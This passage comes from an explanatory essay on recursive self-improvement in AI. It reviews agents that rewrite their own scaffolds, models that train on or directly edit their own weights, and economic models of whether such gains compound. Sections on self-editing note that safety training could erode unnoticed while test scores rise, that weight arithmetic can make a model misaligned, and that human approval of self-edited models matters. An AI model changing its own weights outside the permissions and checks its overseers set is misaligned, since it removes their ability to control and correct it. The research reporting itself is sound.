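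The agents' improvement curves are too short and noisy to show whether they flatten. The Darwin Gödel Machine's curve flattened early when the original agent made all the modifications, but the paper leaves open whether the full version would have kept improving after round 80. AIDE² was still finding improvements at round 85, but two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured shrinking gains in agents that revised their solutions to tasks, not their own scaffolds. They also found that the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next in records of real programming work, including work people did before AI tools. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so a successful agent's curve has to flatten even if its model is capable of more.

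OpenHands, a hand-written open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. A competent team could therefore have produced the entire gain by hand. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent clearly beat Aider, a popular hand-written agent. In the AIDE² experiment, the engineers' agent scored about 60% of the way from the starting grade to the final one.

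Starting from a weak scaffold makes self-modification look more powerful than it is. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists one system, Live-SWE-agent, that builds its own tools while it works. The system started at 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified and gained less than five percentage points.

It is easier to tell whether a stronger model raises the ceiling, because several groups have run the same procedure, or even the same scaffold, on different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports the most careful of these comparisons, with twelve runs per setting and scores from tasks that the search never used. Its method predicts how good an edit will be before testing it.

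| Model | Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 23.0% | 33.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 19.0% | 59.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
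| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0% | 28.4% | Darzi and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4% | 65.2% | Darzi and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | Liu and colleagues |

The first three rows use the same evolved scaffold. The search that produced it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scaffold also raised o3-mini's score by ten points and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by forty. The three models' starting scores were within four points of each other, so those scores did not indicate how much each model could do with better tools.

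In the Polyglot rows, replacing the model raised the score more than rewriting the scaffold did for two pairs of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% with the starting scaffold, more than o3-mini scored after 80 rounds of evolution. GPT-4o's best average was 28.4%, about half of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored before any search.

In the Qwen result, by contrast, a small model gained more than forty points from changes to its scaffold alone, so a fixed model's ceiling can be far above its first score. That gain is hard to compare with the six to eight points that Darzi and colleagues found, because the experiments used different starting scaffolds and test procedures. Still, the result shows that a model's score with a basic scaffold can't be treated as a measure of what the model could do after rewriting that scaffold.

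Strong models may also be better at rewriting their own code. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process. This process outperformed the standard methods with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one.

The second premise holds for coding and for some kinds of AI research. The ceiling is also real, since an old model with a very good scaffold can remain well behind a new model with a plain one. But this is limited reassurance, because nobody knows in advance where a given model's ceiling is, and the "modest" version of the argument for danger requires only a few useful improvements.

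### Getting past the ceiling

The ceiling argument also depends on the weights staying fixed, but an agent with a better scaffold could help change them. A scaffold is a general-purpose program, so it could contain code to train a new model. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents rewriting their own training scripts, but left this out of their experiments because training is expensive. More ordinarily, the improved agent could work on the next model alongside the developer's staff.

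AIDE² is the best evidence that scaffold improvements help agents build other models. One of its three families of selection tasks was training models to reach a target score. The final agent did at least as well as the engineers' agent on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and on FML-Bench, which uses real research code. These are small tasks with a clear numerical target. They are very different from training a frontier model, where a single attempt can occupy a data centre and much of the difficulty is deciding what to try. Still, the agent got better at building other models even though its own model, Gemini 3 Flash, never changed.

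If that work did produce a stronger model, the old scaffold might still help, as the SWE-bench scaffold did when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5. It might also add almost nothing, like the Polyglot scaffold, which raised either Claude model's score by about one point. It could even make the model perform worse. Robeyns and colleagues tried their agent on difficult mathematics and science questions, where o3-mini alone, at its high-effort setting, scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science. The full agent averaged 76% and barely improved over later rounds. They suspect that some of the steps it added to encourage reasoning interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

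## Models that change their own weights

Rewriting a scaffold can't take an agent beyond what its model is capable of, so going further requires different weights. A language model can help change its own weights in two ways. It can write training data or choose settings for its own fine-tuning, and a standard training program then adjusts the weights. It can also write code that edits the weights directly. Researchers have trained models on self-written data for several years, but the first report of a model improving itself by direct editing came in November 2026.

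### SEAL

An early method, STaR (2022), has a model write out its reasoning on many problems. The method keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process, as *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. People decide every part of this process except the model's attempts.

SEAL, a system from MIT, leaves more to the model. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to write "self-edits", which are texts containing training data, training settings or both. In the main experiment, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B had to absorb short passages well enough to answer questions about them from memory. One round goes like this:

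1. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. It writes five such lists for each of 50 passages.
2. A training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and a grader compares the answers with a key.
4. For each passage, the program keeps the list whose copy scored best. It then fine-tunes the original model to write lists like the 50 winners.

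Step 2 applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the weights $\theta$ using the self-edit $SE$, which produces $\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$. The score of $\theta'$ determines whether step 4 reinforces $SE$. A copy of the model learns the passage in step 2, and the model itself learns to write better training material in step 4, so SEAL is a small example of a system improving its own method of improvement.

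| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own lists, before any practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Its own lists after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With single passages, about half of the 14-point gain came from writing lists at all, and the other half came from practice at writing them. After two rounds of practice, the small model's lists were slightly more useful to it than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

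In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. These settings included whether to add rotated copies of the puzzles and how fast to learn. After practice at choosing settings, its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before practice and 100% with settings people had worked out. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles and picked ones the model could solve with good settings, so these figures don't measure performance on ARC as a whole.

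The method is slow because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 trials took about six hours on two high-end chips.

### Forgetting

Most of these results come from a single update to a fresh model. A model that keeps updating itself runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned earlier. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one passage can worsen answers about another. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on a short series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse.

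Results were much worse over a longer series of updates. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL's kind of update to 100 passages, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered only 1.30% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.17% for the original model, which had not trained on any of them.

Their own system, SCoL, has the model name up to ten of its 28 layers and confines each update to those. During training, a choice of layers earns the reward

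$$r = u - \lambda f$$

where $u$ is accuracy on the new passage, $f$ is the accuracy lost on earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts. Accuracy on earlier passages at the end of the series was 14.64% with $\lambda = 0$ and 20.46% with $\lambda = 1$. This is a large improvement on 1.30%, but it is still below the score of the untouched model. The model's choice of layers also did little to prevent forgetting, since always updating the last ten layers gave 20.10%. It was more helpful for learning the new passage.

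SCoL did better on long documents, which the model learned in pieces. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it answered 42.3% of questions without the text in its prompt, compared with 38.0% for the same model with the whole document in its prompt. The test covered only 40 documents, so the difference may be due to chance.

Another remedy for forgetting uses a frozen copy of the model from before the update. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the copy generates questions and answers from its existing knowledge, and the training program mixes these with the new material. The experiments also showed that average accuracy can hide forgetting, so checking a self-updating model by its overall score can miss the problem. Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026), in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, use a frozen copy's predictions to shrink any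 update that conflicts with them. Within one model family, their method undid a larger share of the forgetting in larger models.

Forgetting is a serious technical limit, but probably not a permanent one. An operator who has kept the old weights can restore them. Damage is harder to deal with when nobody notices it, for example when the effects of a model's safety training weaken while its test scores keep rising.

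### Editing the numbers directly

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. In each session the model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems and a Python environment in which it could read and replace weights. The environment blocked training programs and gradients, which ordinary training uses to work out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

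The model could also run itself up to 20 times. It could use a run to compare the edited and unedited weights on the same problems, or to read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

In one early session, the model had 4,096 tokens for each answer. About 80% of its answers hit that limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but often failed to come to an end. It then compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and edited the late layers, where the two differed most. Its tests showed that these edits mostly made things worse. Eventually it tried layer 8 of 64, using 20 answers of each kind to estimate the direction $u$ in which the hidden states differed. It removed 5% of that direction from the two matrices $W$ through which the layer writes its output:

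$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

Accuracy on 490 new problems, now with a limit of 16,384 tokens, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with better testing. The model could compare up to four edits at once. Before it submitted an edit, the software tested that edit on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't access during the session. The model received the result and chose whether to submit the edit.

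| Session | Edit | Change on the 490 problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +0.5 points (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Subtracted five times a measured direction in layer 63 | +4.0 points (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit | Not tested |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew its edit after the check on reserved problems | Not tested |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +6.6 points (5.0 to 8.1) |

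The edit in session 8 simply raised a setting for the 48 layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. The model's explanation is that the higher setting makes old content fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

A gain of 6.6 points amounts to about 32 more correct answers each time the model works through the 490 problems. Fan and colleagues chose the problems, the number of answers, the statistical test and its threshold before evaluating the layer-8 edit, and used the same procedure for later edits. The original and edited models answered every problem eight times with matching random seeds. For each problem, the researchers subtracted the original model's share of correct answers from the edited model's share, then averaged the differences. To see whether luck could explain the average, they flipped the signs of the differences at random 100,000 times. For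 session 8, the probability of a gain this large by chance was below one in 100,000. The improvement is real, though 6.6 points may be slightly too high because it is the best result of several sessions.

The edited model did better because it finished more of its answers, as the share that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Dividing accuracy by the share of finished answers gives about 86% both before and after the edit, so the finished answers were no more reliable. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in a repeating loop, and a higher token limit would probably have let it complete many of the other unfinished ones. That would have required more computation for every long answer, whereas using the edited model requires no extra computation.

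Much less is known about side effects. In 439 of 3,920 pairs of answers, only the answer with the edit was correct, and in 182 only the answer without it was, though some of these differences are random. Fan and colleagues tested the model's edits to itself only on mathematics, so the experiment wouldn't have detected whether the edits made the model worse at translation or more willing to help with a crime.

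They did test a different kind of edit more widely. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, and the copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight 1,397 times the median size in its matrix. It capped the extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix, which the model had correctly identified, would have brought the copy to 55.0%, so capping the other 19 weakened the repair. The repair also worked on image tasks that the model hadn't used to develop it.

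Three smaller models from the same family did badly at both tasks. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, wrote mostly broken code and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, kept going even though the edited version solved nothing in any test, and withdrew the edits at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm, and it submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

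Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair task supports this fairly well, because all four models worked under the same limits and only the largest succeeded. The evidence on self-improvement is weaker. With the same token limit as the smaller models, the 27-billion-parameter model also failed to improve itself, though it detected the failure and undid its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with shorter answers and therefore faster tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions.

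### How much does a model need to understand?

The 27-billion-parameter model measured a difference between good and bad answers, changed something related to that difference and checked the result, so it didn't have to interpret its weights one by one. Its theories were often wrong, as the failed edits to the late layers show, but it caught most of the mistakes by testing.

Useful changes to a network can also be much simpler than the network. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a very small addition to a 32-billion-parameter model, using a single direction for each matrix it changed, and recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that retraining all the parameters would give. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding or removing the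 resulting direction changed how much a model flattered its users, and could make it misaligned.

In both cases, ordinary training found the direction. These results make it more plausible that a model could change itself a great deal with a small edit, but they don't show that it could find such an edit by reasoning. Correcting a badly chosen setting is also much easier than adding a new skill, such as a language the model has never learned.

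### The need for a verifier

A model can reliably improve only at tasks whose results can be checked. SEAL needed questions with known answers for every passage, and the weight-editing sessions needed graded mathematics problems. In sessions 5 and 6, the check on reserved problems led the model to drop edits it had intended to keep.

Without an outside check, a model has to judge its own outputs. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this self-feedback as biased and unstable, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adds that models routinely fail to correct their own errors. If a model is confident in a wrong answer, training on its own feedback can reinforce the error.

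One reply is that judging an answer is often easier than producing it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write test questions while the passage is in its context and answer them later without the passage. For long documents, SCoL needed no reference answers in training because it rewarded updates that made the text easier for the model to predict. Neither method checks whether the passage is true.

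Another reply is that the need for a verifier matters least in some of the areas most relevant to self-improvement, such as programming and mathematics. Tests can check a program, and some mathematics problems have known answers.

Even a sound verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained two small models on programming problems, with an outside program grading every solution. Their scores on the same kind of problem rose quickly and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods of keeping the weights close to their earlier values didn't prevent the collapse.

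### Training on one's own output

When successive models train on text that earlier ones produced, rare kinds of content gradually disappear and the output becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse. In self-training, easy problems can also dominate the training data, because the model produces far more usable solutions to them than to hard ones.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tracked this process over 15 rounds. In the loop it studied most closely, one part of the system wrote mathematics questions and another answered each one several times. The most common answer counted as correct, and both parts then trained on the results. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at 42.99% in round 4 and fell to 28.93% by round 15. The average number of different correct solutions across eight attempts at each problem also fell, from 2.6 to 1.4. All six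 self-training methods in the study showed the same rise, plateau and decline.

The decline is avoidable. After each round, Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on that round's data and measured how well it predicted the next round's:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the small model's average prediction error, $D_t$ is the new data and $D_{t-1}$ is the data the small model trained on. When $C_t$ is close to zero, the latest round of data contains almost nothing new. This happened one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two such rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, less than a percentage point below the best possible stopping time.

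But stopping also ends the self-improvement. The system improved further only when it was given problems from outside, which raised its average mathematics score by another two points. Without outside input, such a system seems to stop improving fairly soon. An agent with access to the internet or a laboratory can get that input, so this limit may not hold it back for long.

### Limits of access

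Most commercial models can't edit themselves in any of these ways because their developers don't give them write access to their weights, though the developers could. Qwen3.5-27B's weights are public, and each of the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics chip, so anyone with similar equipment could give the model the same access.

Better methods could loosen the technical limits of forgetting, unreliable self-judgement, the exhaustion of self-made data and a poor understanding of the weights. The people who control the machines decide whether a model can write to its weights, see an answer key, run tests and replace the version in use. Fan and colleagues granted most of these permissions, but the model conducting each session kept running on its original weights, and its edits affected only the version under test. The researchers recommend evaluating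 every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before anyone uses it. A model without write access can still take part in training its successor, which is a separate route to better weights.

### From one edit to a loop

In Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, the submitted edits raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, each edit replacing the one before. Fan and colleagues present the sessions as a series in which accuracy "only rises", but the rise is no evidence that one edit helped to produce the next. Every session started from the original weights, and the sessions differed only in their random seeds. Three such gains would come out in ascending order one time in six by chance.

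A single successful edit shows that a model with access to its weights can make itself more capable at a task, so the first two premises of the argument for danger can hold for weights as well as for scaffolds. The edit doesn't show that the new model is better at finding the next one. To test that, researchers could have the edited model and the original work on the same weights in separate sets of sessions, then compare the edits they find.

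The edited model might be better at editing itself, because a model that gets stuck less often might complete more useful work in a session. But the gains so far came from fixing one defect, which limits how far they can go. If the model finished every answer and still got 86% of them right, its accuracy would rise to 86%, from 63.8% after session 8. To improve further, it would have to find a different weakness. Five of the eight sessions also produced no edit, but each session takes only a few hours, so a loop could continue through many failures.

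The larger doubt is whether edits that help separately would still help together. SEAL's updates worked well one at a time, but after a hundred in a row the model could barely answer the questions. Small direct edits may interfere with one another less, but Fan and colleagues haven't tried combining even two.

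## Whether improvements compound

Better evidence on whether improvements compound comes from AI companies, where each generation of models helps people build the next. Economists have for decades modelled a similar process, in which inventors build on earlier technology. These economic models turn Chalmers's proportionality thesis into a condition that is measurable in principle.

### The condition

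*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies one of these models to AI. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, or compute. AI capability, $C$, depends on $A$ and on the amount of compute used in training. New discoveries raise $A$ at the rate $\dot{A}$.

The model works with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Existing algorithms have a direct effect on new discoveries, $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, which can help or hurt: researchers have more to build on, but they have already made the easy discoveries. There is also an effect through AI itself, since better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models help with research. That effect is the product of two elasticities, one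 for each step. The total is

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

If human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, growth accelerates only when $\mathcal{E}$ exceeds 1. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the pace of discovery, $\dot{A}$, divided by $A$. If $A$ rises by 1% and the pace of discovery rises by only 0.8%, the growth rate falls, even though researchers are discovering more than before.

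Suppose that the direct elasticity is 0.5 and that capability rises in step with efficiency. If 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, the total is 0.8. If AI is more useful to researchers and the figure is 0.7%, the total is 1.2. With constant elasticities, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\mathcal{E}-1}$, so an eightfold gain in efficiency multiplies it by

$$8^{-0.2} \approx 0.66 \quad\text{or}\quad 8^{0.2} \approx 1.52$$

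Growth has slowed to about 66% of its initial rate with a total of 0.8, and has risen to about 152% of it with a total of 1.2.

The two paths then keep separating. At an elasticity of 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15% longer than the one before, while at 1.2 each takes about 13% less time, so all future doublings together would take less than eight times as long as the first. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this second kind of growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. No real process could do that, because some input would run short and the elasticity would fall, leaving a growth spurt, possibly a very large one.

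Both paths contain a feedback loop, so AI can help build AI without growth speeding up. In this model, growth could slow even with research fully automated and Good's machines doing all the designing, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort ($R$), and rearrange:

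$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\cdot\varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research. They set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate from past models that $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

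Their estimate of the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives $\ln 4/16 \approx 0.09$. Meeting the threshold over the whole period would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

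All of this is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. Changing a single number can reverse the conclusion:

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |

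The fourfold figure is probably too high. On a natural reading, it means that AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each actual hour, meetings included. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, and the speedup has become hard to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an early 2025 experiment that found AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, and a follow-up with newer tools that gave unreliable results, partly because many programmers refused to do any of the tasks without AI.

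The loop seems to be getting stronger, however. Cunningham and colleagues think that a point on the index adds more research productivity than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise above 15%. The tenfold figure for algorithmic progress is also a published estimate they cite, but research effort may have been growing faster than threefold too, which would raise the threshold again. On average, the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself from early 2025 to mid-2026, but the calculation provides little evidence about whether this is still true with the newest models.

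### Experiments need compute

Researchers need chips to test ideas for better training methods. If thinking and experiments complement each other, as drivers and lorries do, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same data centre. If they are substitutes, more thought could replace some of the experiments, for instance by picking the few worth running.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' hiring and compute purchases to study whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements. They collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. The elasticity of substitution,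 $\sigma$, is the percentage by which a company's ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Their basic model gave $\sigma = 2.58$, so labour could easily substitute for compute. They then counted only experiments close to the size of the best current models, because a small experiment may not reveal much about a large model. The best models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. This version gave $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

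The disagreement matters a great deal, because Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that an AI can already replace human researchers completely. They write the pace of discovery as

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $L$ is human and AI labour, $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ is the direct effect of existing algorithms and $\lambda$ is the return to research effort. With substitutes, growth becomes explosive on fixed hardware if $\phi + \lambda > 1$, which they consider possible. With complements, it takes $\phi > 1$. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

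The data can't establish which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious problem for the version that counts experiments. Their staff numbers also include employees who aren't researchers.

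One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu's model already allows for this, and a fixed advantage from extrapolating, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. The reply works only if automated researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, which is possible but is an additional assumption.

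Many past algorithmic discoveries help mainly in very large training runs, which suggests that algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing. A better reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that companies may have found those algorithms because they kept getting bigger computers. With a fixed amount of compute, an AI could look for methods that improve small runs, as university laboratories already do.

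Compute can also grow. A more capable model earns its developer more money, which buys more chips to train a better model. Including this loop makes the condition for acceleration easier to meet, though the loop is slower than one involving only software because it runs through the wider economy.

### Data, judgement and the slowest part of the work

Some apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes most of it to data. Companies seem able to gain only once from filtering the text that models first train on. Practice tasks for later training are easier to produce in quantity, and AI systems could help design them. Relying on AI systems for this is risky, because accuracy in the self-training experiments fell once a model's own output stopped containing anything new.

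Research also depends on judging which questions are worth asking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations for its researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice, so it is hard to train a model to choose well.

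Models do better at smaller decisions. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choices that come up in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Human judgement is still a bottleneck, but it may not be for long.

A bottleneck can limit the benefit of a large improvement elsewhere. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If that process becomes a hundred times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Further work on the same process could save at most another 0.5 units. Some processes also have a limit on how efficient they can become. For example, code that already gets half of the possible work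 out of a chip can at most double in speed.

This could end a period of rapid improvement. It could also limit the acceleration to tasks with checkable answers, because the loop can continue as long as AI gets better at AI research. Even then, the acceleration could be dangerous, since breaking into computers is also a task with checkable results.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct elasticity is well below 1, and steady growth has required more and more researchers. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that progress in those fields would not accelerate without another feedback loop.

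AI agents seem to run out of ideas faster than people. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent found its first gains for much less, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Two of the researchers compare the agent to an apple picker who quickly takes everything within reach and then finds hardly any more. This result comes from one run and shows the effect of spending more on the same agent, so a more capable agent might find further gains.

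Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made a more general sceptical case in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). A company like Intel already uses the combined intelligence of thousands of engineers, along with its own latest chips, to design better chips. This has produced decades of impressive progress but no explosion. Naam also expected each step up in intelligence to be harder to design than the last, so even a machine smarter than its makers might manage only a small further step.

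The comparison with Intel has a weakness: faster chips helped engineers run simulations but never did the engineers' jobs, so better chips did little to speed up chip design. A model that writes code and plans experiments replaces some of the scarce human labor. Naam's point about difficulty is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on who does the work. Under the elasticity condition, though, rising difficulty slows the loop without necessarily breaking it. For improvements to keep compounding, AI's contribution has to rise faster than the difficulty does. We can't learn from past industries whether it will, because none of them had a product that could take over its own research.

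### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

This is a very large gain in a skill that matters for building AI, but it doesn't mean that AI research went 52 times faster, or even 17 times faster than the year before. The test compares the result with the original code, which may have been very inefficient. Code that a company's engineers have already tuned leaves much less room for improvement. Researchers also still have to decide what to train, and if slow code was only one of several delays in a project, the project would speed up by far less than the code.

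Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but the company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher gets done.

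METR measured the pace of AI progress at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks going through the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

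Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier figures for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, where models have been improving fastest.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 1.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

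A new training method can greatly speed up AI progress without recursive self-improvement. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. They probably don't explain METR's result, since they were already common during much of the period that METR used for comparison.

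Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Testing the elasticity condition requires this information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration, but readers have to take this on trust too. METR's judgement carries some weight because it took no payment and had access that no outsider had before, but it isn't equivalent to a published measurement.

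Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a stronger conclusion from the result. If AI has doubled the pace of progress overall, she argues, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that:

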